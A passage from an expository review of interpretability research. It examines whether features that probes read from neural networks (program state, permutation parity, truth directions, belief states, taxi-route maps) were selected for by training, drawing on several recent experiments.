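Measuring the second term directly would require training another network. But if *M*′ only swaps "move" and "turnLeft", renaming the two commands turns each set of meanings into the other. *A*(*M*′, *M*) should then equal *A*(*M*, *M*′), which Jin and Rinard could measure with the network they already had. For this swap, the gap was about the same as in the main experiment.

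The network therefore encodes these states partly because the commands had these meanings in training. But this doesn't show that the feature was selected for tracking the state. Hearts would make different noises if they had evolved to pump differently, yet they weren't selected for making noises. To show that the feature was selected for tracking, we would also need evidence that encoding the state helped to lower the loss.

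Jin and Rinard measured probe accuracy about ten times in the second half of training, when probe accuracy and the share of working programs were both mostly rising. Any two quantities that rise together will be correlated, so this correlation doesn't show that one contributed to the other. Training also didn't directly reward either of them.

The correlation has at least two explanations. The network might work out where the robot is after each command and use this to choose the next one. In that case, training could have selected the feature because it tracks the robot. Or the network might work out the whole program from the grids and then keep track of its place in the program. The intermediate states might then be readable as by-products of working out the program, even if the network never used them again. The probes' success with future states fits the second explanation at least as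 well as the first.

Editing the activations could help to show whether the network uses the direction it encodes. If a researcher changed the encoded direction from north to east halfway through a program, a network that used it should write different turns from then on. Jin and Rinard didn't try this. They also averaged the activations over all layers, so their probes can't show whether the state is available early enough to affect the next command.

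A probe can read information from a network's activations well before the network can use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave language models short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. They trained a probe at each layer to read the answer, and also copied the activations into a second prompt that contained the question but not the code. In their main model, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers (about 38% of the model's depth) before the model's remaining layers could produce it from the copied activations.

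Task accuracy can also rise alongside a feature that the network barely needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to track which still-open bracket was opened most recently, but it doesn't need the depth, which is the number of open brackets. Yet within the first 5,000 of 500,000 training steps, a probe could read the depth well, and task accuracy was already near its maximum.

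Sharma and colleagues removed the directions encoding depth from the activations of networks trained on harder versions of the task, and accuracy didn't fall. Blocking attention to the matching open bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection. A correlation over training would have made depth look as important as the attention step. But depth may not be purely a by-product, because other edits suggested that it helps the network choose where to attend. The probe read depth after the second layer, which is the last, when the attention step had already finished.

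Researchers can also repeat an edit at several points in training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave saved versions of the language model Pythia-1.4B a list of names, each paired with a task, and then asked for one person's task. When the model was wrong, they pushed its activations towards the correct answer. This fixed 9 of 324 errors after 1,000 training steps, 239 of 298 after 8,000, and 241 of 271 at the end. Pushing towards the answer a probe read from the activations fixed 3, 56 and 174 of these errors at the same three points.

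By step 8,000, the later layers already responded strongly to an edit in the right direction, although the probe's own outputs were much less useful until later. The comparison is rough because the edited layer changed between versions. It also shows only that the later layers respond to such an edit, and the unedited model may not rely on the same direction. Still, a similar test on the robot network would provide more evidence about selection than the correlation does.

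### Different ways to track the same state

Even when a network clearly tracks a state, training may have produced several methods for doing so. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies networks that track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 shuffles. The loss rewards the correct arrangement after every shuffle, so training certainly selected for outputting the right state.

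The networks learned one of two methods. In the first, each layer combines neighbouring blocks of shuffles, so that the blocks double in length. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the shuffles, then after layer *l* the activations at position *t* hold the combined effect of the last 2*ˡ* shuffles:

*h* = *a*₍*ₜ* ₋ ₂*ˡ* ₊ ₁₎ … *aₜ*

Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, since 2⁷ is 128. The network computes the effects of blocks of shuffles in its middle layers instead of following the row from one shuffle to the next. The current arrangement appears only once a block reaches back to the start.

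The second method begins with *parity*, which is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to reach the current arrangement. A network can find the parity by counting the odd shuffles, regardless of their order. It then works out the rest of the arrangement much as in the first method.

With either method, a probe could read the arrangement more accurately in deeper layers, but it could read parity in early layers only in networks that used the second method. Networks that used the first method usually generalised better to long sequences. Those that used the second still got parity right at lengths where they got the full arrangement wrong.

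Sometimes changing only the order of the training examples changed which method a network learned. Li, Guo and Andreas could also push networks towards the second method by training them on parity first. So the parity feature in some networks is partly an accident of training, like the circles that survived in modular addition because they started out strong. Selection for finding the right arrangement explains why a network has some method of doing so, but not why that method uses parity.

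Networks can also stop at parity. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained transformers on similar tasks and found that they often identified a class of possible states but guessed within it. Four objects have 24 arrangements, 12 even and 12 odd. If a network knows the parity and nothing else, its accuracy should be

accuracy on the full state ≈ accuracy on the class ÷ size of the class

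After five million training steps, one transformer correctly identified the parity 99.67% of the time at positions 17 to 100. When it had the parity right, it chose the exact arrangement 8.28% of the time, close to 1/12.

The loss rewarded the exact arrangement throughout, so rewarding a network for tracking the whole state doesn't guarantee that it will learn a feature that does so. Zhang and Li looked for a reason in the gradients. Individual examples pushed the network to distinguish between arrangements of the same parity, but these pushes almost cancelled out. In nine transformers, the size of the combined push at position 40 was only 0.8% to 3.3% of the total when the sizes of the individual pushes were added up. It is unclear whether the cancellation caused the networks to get stuck, because changing the gradients did not help them track the exact state for longer.

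Parity also has an exact stand-in, because the arrangement is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd shuffles. A feature that tracks the parity of the objects' arrangement therefore also tracks whether the number of odd-shuffle tokens is odd.

The same is true of the robot's direction, which depends only on how many left and right turns came before, not on their order. Its position does depend on the order of the commands. For the probe with two hidden layers, accuracy on direction barely changed between one command and five, from 89.1% to 87.1%, while accuracy on position fell from 93.3% to 74.9%. We'd expect this if the network counted turns, but position also gets harder to predict because the robot can reach more squares. Being able to read the position from the network is therefore better evidence that it follows the program than being able to read the direction.

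Recurrent networks, which update a stored summary after each input, can track partial states that a count would not capture. Zhang and Li trained six of them on even shuffles of five objects. All six passed through a stage in which they could locate two of the objects but did no better than chance at choosing among the three possible arrangements of the others.

To test whether the networks used this partial state, Zhang and Li copied a few components of the stored summary from one sequence into another. Over the next 50 shuffles, 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions followed the two objects from the first sequence. This shows that the networks used the partial state, which helps lower the loss because knowing where two objects are cuts the possible arrangements from 60 to three.

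### When the text reveals the state

Ordinary code often contains the values that a probe is supposed to find. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested four code models on real Python functions and trained probes to read a variable's final value. The probes were 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as guessing among the values visible in the prompt. In another task, where objects move between boxes, probes read an object's original location with 54% to 87% accuracy but its current location with at most 29%. Jin and Rinard's design largely avoids this problem because the intermediate grids never appear in the text.

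Some newer models instead train on the trace itself. In the format described by *Debugging code world models* (2026), each executed line is followed by the values of the program's variables. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), Code World Model was the first language model with openly released weights to train on Python traces at a large scale. It has 32 billion parameters, and its traces came from more than 120 million functions. The loss directly rewards these models for writing out the correct state, so an accurate probe for the next state is less surprising than in Jin and Rinard's network.

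In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) wrote shuffles as Python commands that reassign five variables, and varied how often print statements showed some of the values. When they fine-tuned an existing transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, its accuracy fell quickly as the print statements became rarer, even when each command swapped only two variables.

They also trained three networks of the same size from scratch on programs with up to eight commands between print statements. An ordinary transformer failed to track the variables. A recurrent network called DeltaNet succeeded only in a version that allowed a wider range of updates, and that version also worked on longer programs than it had trained on.

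The difference comes down to one number. A DeltaNet head updates its stored values by multiplying them by the matrix

*I* − β*kk*ᵀ

where *k* is a direction of length one and β controls the strength of the update. Suppose that the head stores two variables and *k* = (1, −1)/√2. If β = 2, the matrix swaps the two values. If β = 1, it replaces both with their average, and the network can no longer tell them apart. The standard version limits β to 1, while the successful one allows values up to 2.

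In the successful network, one head in the twelfth layer consistently set β close to 2. Siems and colleagues capped β at 1 in each head of that layer in turn, and accuracy fell only when they capped this head. All three networks trained on the same traces with the same loss, so training rewarded tracking the variables equally in each, but only the network that could swap two stored values learned to track them.

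## What do models learn when truth or hidden state departs from token frequency?

In the experiments so far, a network could usually be right about the world by reproducing its training data. Random Othello games contain only legal moves, so a network that matches the frequency of moves in each position also distinguishes legal moves from illegal ones. Some researchers have built data in which the simplest token statistics don't reveal which answer is true, or the state of the process that generates the tokens. Each design rules out some of the substitutes a network could learn in place of the truth or the hidden state, but leaves others available.

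### Right and wrong answers that are equally common

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained networks on mathematical problems that each appear twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with the working written out. In one version, the errors are random, so a step might turn 6x + 15 − 4x into 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c, applies to every problem of a given type. Right and wrong solutions have the same format and frequency, so a network can't pick out the right ones by how often they occur.

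The obvious way to measure a preference is to check whether the network gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one. But suppose the error could take *N* forms, and the network gives 1/2 to the correct solution and 1/(2*N*) to each error. The correct solution wins every comparison if *N* is at least 2, although the network is only reproducing frequencies. Krestnikov therefore adds up every error that the generator could have produced:

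share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false*ᵢ*))

A network that matches frequencies scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.500, no matter how many forms the error can take. The table gives the results as percentages. The last column covers only problems whose right and wrong solutions are equally long, because shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities.

| Parameters | Random errors, all possible errors counted | Random errors, only the error in the corpus counted | One false rule |
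|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 49.3% |

With random errors, only the largest of these networks favoured the correct solutions. Small networks give some probability to strings that never occurred, so their low scores don't show a preference for errors. On a related arithmetic corpus with no errors, the smallest network scored 64.1% and the largest 99.7%, when both should have scored 100%. On a differently built corpus, the largest network scored 59.4%.

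With a single false rule, the correct solutions had no advantage at any network size. Krestnikov also made the false solutions more common. The smallest network then ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were.

In the random-error corpus, the correct solution is both true and the only one that follows from the problem by a rule. The false-rule corpus separates these properties by making the false solutions follow a rule too, just as adding a small ball of another colour would separate size from colour in Sober's toy. These false solutions did as well as the correct ones, so the correct solutions' advantage in the random-error corpus doesn't seem to have come from their truth.

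Training may not have selected for the advantage at all. When right and wrong solutions are equally common, the loss is lowest at a share of exactly one half. A network that gives 59% to the correct solution and 41% to the errors has a higher loss, by about 0.016 per solution:

−½ ln 0.59 − ½ ln 0.41 − ln 2 ≈ 0.016

The preference may arise because a network learns one rule that covers many problems sooner than it memorises thousands of unrelated errors. It could also be partly an effect of the measure, which ignores strings that are neither the correct solution nor a listed error. A network that gave 50% of its probability to the correct solution and 15% to unlisted strings would also score about 59%.

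### Compressible or just predictable?

The paper's title refers to a different explanation, that training favours whichever system is more compressible. Lowering the loss is equivalent to finding a shorter code for the data, and a compact system of rules takes less space to store than a long list of errors. On this view, truth has an advantage only because errors are usually harder to compress. Krestnikov designed two experiments to test this and now concludes that neither supports it.

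In one experiment, the corpus contained several false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. With two false rules instead of one, the correct solution was more probable than the false one in 79.1% of pairs, up from 47.0%. But the correct solution's share of the total probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The apparent gain came from splitting the same total probability of false solutions between two strings.

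The other experiment used a single false rule and varied how much a network had to store to apply it. The corpus replaced the first product *a* · *b* in a calculation with

*a* · *b* + *T*[|*a*| mod *L*]

where *T* is a fixed table of *L* numbers. If networks resist rules that take more space, the correct share should rise with *L*. In the 86-million-parameter networks, it was 55.6% for a table of one number, then 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for tables of 4, 16 and 64.

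The table of one number is an exception to the earlier result. It is a single consistent false rule, but the correct solutions still had an advantage. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Perhaps the network has to compute *a* · *b* for either answer, and the false answer takes an extra step.

Predictability fits the results better. In a further experiment, Krestnikov always scored the correct solution against the same list of about 17 possible errors, but varied how the corpus chose which error to print. These are the shares on new problems for networks with 474 million parameters:

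| What determines the error | Correct share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem (networks never learned this) | 54.8% |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The correct solutions had an advantage only when the network couldn't predict the error. The contrast between chance and one digit held in networks with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

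Although the correct solution's share was 43.4%, the network still favored it over the one error that the false rule picked out, giving it 65.1% of the probability split between the two. These figures imply that the network gave somewhat under a quarter of the counted probability to that error and about a third to errors the rule would not have chosen. The network may simply have been less certain about the arithmetic. A predictable rule also takes less capacity to store, so the experiment can't fully separate predictability from compressibility.

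In Krestnikov's design, an answer's frequency cannot stand in for truth, but its predictability from the problem still can. One result suggests that truth might have a further advantage when facts have to fit together. When Krestnikov added checks that linked different kinds of problem, the proportion of pairs in which the correct solution beat the false rule rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest networks and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the largest. But Krestnikov measured this only by comparing pairs, which can overstate a preference.

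### Beliefs about a hidden state

Unlike the truths of arithmetic, the state of a world changes, and the tokens may not fully reveal it. A simple model of this is a *hidden Markov process*, a machine with a fixed set of states that prints a token each time it moves from one state to another. The probabilities of the next token and the next state depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

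Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three states are S₀ (about to print 0), S₁ (about to print 1) and S_R (about to print a random digit). The observer's *belief state* is a list η of the probabilities that the machine is in each state. After a token *x*, the ideal observer updates it to

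η′ = η*T*⁽*ˣ*⁾ / (η*T*⁽*ˣ*⁾**1**)

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix *T*⁽*ˣ*⁾ is the probability that a machine in state *i* prints *x* and moves to state *j*. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so dividing by that sum makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), in the order S₀, S₁, S_R, and sees a 0. If the machine was in S₀, it certainly printed 0 and moved to S₁, which contributes 1/3. It can't have been in S₁. If it was in S_R, it printed 0 with probability 1/2 and moved to S₀, which contributes 1/6. So

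η*T*⁽⁰⁾ = (1/6, 1/3, 0)

and dividing by the total of 1/2 gives η′ = (1/3, 2/3, 0). Repeating the update gives beliefs for longer sequences:

| Tokens so far | Belief (S₀, S₁, S_R) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |

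The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it. If a network's activations distinguish these two cases, they contain more than the next-token probabilities, an obvious stand-in for the belief state.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two other processes. One, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the 64 activations in the last layer reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which input and refitted the map, the points collapsed to the centre.

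This picture doesn't rule out the possibility that the network represents only next-token probabilities. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that a linear map can recover beliefs about Mess3's hidden state exactly from its next-token probabilities. Any network that predicts the next token well could therefore pass the test.

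The other process does rule it out. It prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about this process, and many of them give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs from any single layer but could from all the layers combined. The distances between the decoded beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs closely (*R*² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31).

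The remaining surrogate is the token sequence, which fully determines the belief state. Two runs with the same tokens produce the same activations in the network, even if the machine is in different states. The network can therefore track at most what can be inferred about the machine from the tokens. Infinitely many machines can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, so the data don't identify a unique machine. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent the states of the smallest one.

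### Keeping distinctions that don't affect the next token

Shai and colleagues argue that training may keep a distinction that doesn't affect the next token because it may affect later ones. A recurrent network has to preserve such a distinction, because its stored summary is all it has from earlier tokens. A transformer can look back at the tokens themselves, so Shai and colleagues say the argument is much less clear for transformers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes their result more strongly, as showing that a transformer with minimal loss *must* represent the whole future.

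The weaker claim seems right. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-digit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Reaching the lowest possible loss therefore doesn't require the pattern they found, so something about gradient descent or the starting weights must also favour it.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) identifies one such influence. Its networks predict the steps of a random walker that has to reach a fixed endpoint on a grid after 20 steps. In one version, obstacles allow the walker to move only up or down from each of three positions. The next-step probabilities are the same at all three, but one of them is the endpoint, so the longer-term futures differ.

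The transformers still kept the positions apart. Their first attention head gives roughly equal weight to all the moves so far, and so computes their average:

(1/*t*) Σ Δ*ᵢ* = **x***ₜ*/*t*

Here Δ*ᵢ* is the *i*-th move and **x***ₜ* is the position after *t* moves. This one step discards the irrelevant order of the moves and keeps the position, which usually matters. The researchers attribute the surplus detail to the architecture, since attention needs so little computation to find the position. Recurrent networks reached the same loss, and a probe could read the position from them too, but it was mixed in with other information.

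The one-layer networks are a particularly clear case of "selection of" without "selection for". In a one-layer transformer, attention's output at one step affects only that step's prediction, because later steps look back at the original tokens. Distinguishing the three positions therefore couldn't have lowered the loss at that step or later. The network distinguishes them because the same averaging is useful everywhere else. The design excludes next-step probabilities as a surrogate for position, but the move counts are still an exact surrogate, since position is just the number of steps right minus left and up minus down.

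*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks use the beliefs they encode, which Shai and colleagues had not done. Its sequences came from two simulated agents that respond to each other. By the end of training, linear probes could read the ideal observer's belief about each agent almost perfectly (*R*² of at least 0.992). Replacing the encoded belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those of an ideal observer with the new belief. However, the edits did not work for every process tested.

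The two separate beliefs don't show that the network discovered two agents, because Ehrlich and colleagues prove that *any* process with two streams of tokens can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. Separate beliefs are also more compact than a joint belief. If one agent has three possible states and the other, together with its pending action, has six, a joint belief needs 3 × 6 − 1 = 17 numbers, while two separate beliefs need only 2 + 5 = 7. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the network learned only a compact description of the token statistics.

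Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six existing language models by giving them long sequences from 40 hidden Markov processes. A linear probe recovered the beliefs with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the three families of processes invented for the study, the activations contained information about beliefs that next-token probabilities couldn't explain. Results for the third family were mixed. Most sequences also gave better results than ones in which each token depended only on the previous one, so very short token patterns don't seem to explain the finding.

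Editing the encoded belief shifted the models' predictions, but Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the next-token part of the belief may be responsible. The next-token probabilities are *p* = η*M*, where *M* lists the chance of each token in each state. If an edit δ changes only the rest of the belief, then δ*M* = 0 and

(η + δ)*M* = η*M*

so the ideal prediction for the next token stays the same. Only later predictions could show whether a model uses this part of the belief. Edits of this kind did change what probes read in later layers, but the effect on later predictions remains unresolved.

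Pretraining probably didn't include the new processes. If it didn't, it can't have selected features for tracking their particular states, but it may have selected for a more general ability to infer hidden states from a sequence.

### Texts that never say what is true

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks can learn truth values without explicit labels. They trained networks on pairs of logical formulas with the same truth value, such as (T∧F)=(F∨F), where T and F stand for true and false, ∧ for "and", and ∨ for "or". The grammar doesn't allow T or F to stand alone on one side of the equation, so no training example directly labels a formula as true or false. None of the test formulas appeared in the training data.

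In the version of the language that Wu and colleagues call *transparent*, each expression has the same value wherever it appears. In the other version, some expressions change the value of symbols elsewhere in the formula. For example, (¬T), or "not true", makes every T in the neighbouring part of the formula mean false. Both versions allow the same formulas but pair them differently.

The researchers compared a network that predicts the next token, like GPT-2, with one that fills in missing tokens, like RoBERTa. They trained a probe to tell whether two formulas had the same value. They also tested the networks directly by giving them a formula, an equals sign and an expression with a blank, such as (T∧_), and checking whether they assigned a higher probability to T or F in the blank. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

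| Network and test | Transparent | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| Next-token, direct | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Fill-in, probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Fill-in, direct | 95.4% | 50.4% |

The fill-in network could evaluate transparent formulas even though the probe found nothing, and a more flexible probe reached 63.8%. So a failed probe doesn't show that a network lacks the information.

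This design excludes explicit labels and memorised formulas as explanations, but it leaves an exact surrogate for truth. Suppose we reinterpret T as false and F as true, and swap the meanings of "and" and "or". Every formula then has the opposite value, so any two formulas that had the same value still match. The same corpus is therefore equally correct under both interpretations. A network can learn from it to sort transparent formulas into two classes, but nothing in the corpus determines which class is true.

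Sorting the formulas by value also reduces the loss only slightly. Knowing the first formula's value gives at most one bit of information about the second, which can lower the total loss by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The average formula has about 49 symbols, so the reduction is at most roughly 0.014 per symbol. When Wu and colleagues trained only on pairs of the form a=b, the probe stayed at chance. Adding lines that repeat a formula, such as a=a, raised its accuracy to 92.7%, and also including each pair in reverse raised it to 98.8%. A network can complete a=a by copying, without evaluating the formula. So whether a feature forms can depend on examples where it barely reduces the loss, perhaps because they teach the network to compare the two sides.

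A further test used ordinary English. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can be true when "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, if she doesn't know that they are the same person. With a verb like "speaks", swapping two names for the same thing doesn't change whether the sentence is true. Probes on GPT-2-XL and BERT-large distinguished the two cases perfectly in simple sentences, where the verb alone gives the answer. When each sentence contained one verb of each kind, accuracy fell to 50.4% and 51.0%. These models are several years old, so the failure is weak evidence about current ones, but the perfect scores show that a surrogate, here the verb, can fully account for a probe's success.

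### How a truth direction forms

Language models often have a direction in their activations that separates true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that training produces this direction because false statements tend to appear together. If a page already contains one false claim, a network can predict the next claim better by giving false claims a higher probability. In a set of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as expected by chance.

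They tested the idea with sequences of four tokens: a subject *x*, an attribute *y*, another subject *x*′ and its attribute *y*′. An example might be "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A network that has memorised the facts can check the first pair to learn whether to trust its memory for the second. If there are very many possible attributes, this lowers the loss on *y*′ by

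*H*(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 when half the sequences are correct, 0.056 when 99% are, 0.008 when 99.9% are, and zero when all of them are.

When 99% of the training sequences were correct, a one-layer network memorised the facts within 1,000 steps. It then predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first pair. A linear probe began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 steps. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the correct attribute after a false pair, which lowered its loss. This truth direction also formed, more slowly, when 99.9% of the sequences were correct, but it never formed when all of them were correct.

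This is good evidence that the feature was selected for, because the researchers removed only the reward for telling true from false, and the feature disappeared. Ravfogel and colleagues also studied a simplified version of the network, with its attention fixed so that it always averaged over all the tokens so far. In this version, however, a truth direction formed even when every training sequence was correct and the direction could not have lowered the loss.

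The way the simplified network stores facts explains this. Let *e* stand for a token's input vector and *u* for its output vector, and let *g*(*x*) be the correct attribute of *x*. If all the stored strengths are equal to 1, the first pair contributes a multiple of

−*eₓ* + *u*_{*g*(*x*)} + *e*_{*g*⁻¹(*y*)} − *u_y*

For "France, Paris", the subject subtracts the France vector and adds the Paris vector, and the attribute does the reverse, so the total is zero. For "France, Rome", the terms for France, Paris, Italy and Rome are all different, so nothing cancels and the total has a squared length of 4. The network then rescales its activations to a standard length. After a true pair, these terms take up less of that length, so the prediction for the next attribute is stronger.

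The truth direction can therefore be a by-product of storing facts. When training could also change the network's attention, and all the sequences were correct, the network learned to attend only to the current token, which removed both the first pair and the truth direction from the calculation. So the simplified network shows selection of a truth direction, while the comparison between 99.9% and 100% correct sequences suggests that fully trained networks keep one for its effect on the loss.

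The feature that training selected for may still not concern truth. False sequences use the same words as true ones, so neither writing style nor any single token can distinguish them. But the correct attribute is also the one that most often follows its subject, so the direction could equally well track whether a pair is true or whether it is the usual pair. Krestnikov's corpora remove that difference in frequency, but they give a network no reason to infer whether a whole document is reliable. Combining the designs would require two equally common sets of facts, with each document using only one. A network could then gain just as much by tracking which set a document uses, but nothing in the data would mark either set as true.

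Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a language model trained on ordinary text. It gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding the difference between its average activations for true and false statements made the correct answer more probable, even after false statements. The model therefore seems to use a similar direction, but its training text probably also repeats familiar truths more often than the test's false alternatives.

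## Can a model predict well without a coherent model of its world?

A network can predict the next token almost perfectly without telling different states of its world apart. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the game and names a column at random will almost always make a legal move. If every combination of column heights is equally likely, the proportion of states with no full column is

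(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

The program contains no information about the board, but only long sequences of moves would reveal this. For example, columns with 500 and 501 discs both have room for the next disc, and differ only in whether the players can add 500 more.

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a network accepts exactly the legal tokens after every legal sequence, it accepts exactly the sequences that its world allows. But a network can be very close to perfect on single tokens and still be far from accepting exactly those sequences.

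They therefore propose two tests that use longer continuations. The *compression* test takes two routes to the same place and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The network accepts a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%. For example, a taxi might reach corner D by driving east and then north, or north and then east. If the network accepts "west, south" after one of these routes but not the other, it fails the test.

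The *distinction* test compares routes that end at different places. Suppose a taxi can go north or east from D, and also from another corner, E. From E it has to turn after one block north, so "north, north" is legal only from D. A network passes if it accepts "north, north" after a route to D and rejects it after a route to E.

### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and the direction of every move, such as N or SE, but not the intersections in between. One data set contained shortest paths, another shortest paths on maps with slightly altered street lengths ("noisy" paths), and a third random walks.

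After training, nearly 100% of each network's top predictions were legal moves, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. The researchers then added detours by replacing the network's choice on a given share of moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. In the table, "distinction" is the share of real differences between places that the network's predictions reflected.

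| Training routes | Location read by a probe | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell to 66% even when detours affected only 1% of moves. The random-walk network performed much better with detours, but it often treated two routes to the same place differently.

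Vafa and colleagues also tried to redraw the street map from 6,400 routes that the random-walk network produced. The redrawn map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's own error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

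They found a similar pattern in Othello. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after detours, but the one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as detours began.

In both worlds, networks did better when random choices had generated the training data. A network trained on shortest paths never has to recover from a wrong turn, so training can't favour a feature that helps only with recovery. But the random-walk data set was also the largest, with 4.7 billion tokens, against 1.7 billion for the noisy paths and 120 million for the shortest paths. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the kind of route from the effect of the amount of data.

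### A good map and a weak sense of place

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same random-walk network. They computed one direction per intersection by averaging the network's activations over many visits and subtracting the average for all intersections. By comparing the activations in the 18th layer with the averages, they could identify the taxi's location 99.7% of the time on new rides.

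To test whether the network uses these directions, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, *X* and *T*, that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at *X*, they changed the activations *x* to

*x*′ = *x* + 1.5*u_T* − 1.5*u_X*

where *u_T* and *u_X* are the directions for the two intersections. In 93.0% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would have been right from *T*. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8.0% of cases when the edit used randomly chosen intersections.

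The network also encodes which streets connect the intersections. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for one intersection to an otherwise neutral prompt, followed it with a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. For 76.6% of 8,934 streets, the direction that grew most was that of the intersection the move leads to.

The network seems to work out each new location of the taxi from its record of earlier locations, not from a running total of moves, which would be an obvious surrogate for location. When the researchers erased earlier locations from the activations on rides of 27 to 34 moves, their accuracy in reading the current location fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing the earlier moves instead left it at 99.0%.

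Beckmann and colleagues attribute the network's failures on Vafa and colleagues' tests to the way it stores the map. The network has directions for 4,516 intersections, but 90% of the variation among those directions lies in 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true intersection is weak and there is a lot of other activity in those dimensions, the direction for a different intersection can become the most active. The network may then choose a move that is legal at that intersection but illegal at the taxi's true one.

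This happens mostly in situations that were rare in training. The rides used to redraw the map had destinations a median of 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. Beckmann and colleagues generated similar rides. States in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go made up 5.4% of the states in those rides but accounted for 57.4% of the failures. In training, they made up 0.1% of states.

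The compression results have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and found that the network represented the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, during the continuations. Because a pair fails if the network rejects even one of 30 continuations, rare errors can lower the score a great deal. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, the score would be

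0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

The errors cluster on long rides. When the researchers kept the two routes fixed and changed the destination from 1–4 moves away to 61–99 moves away, the score fell from 98.3% to 16.7%.

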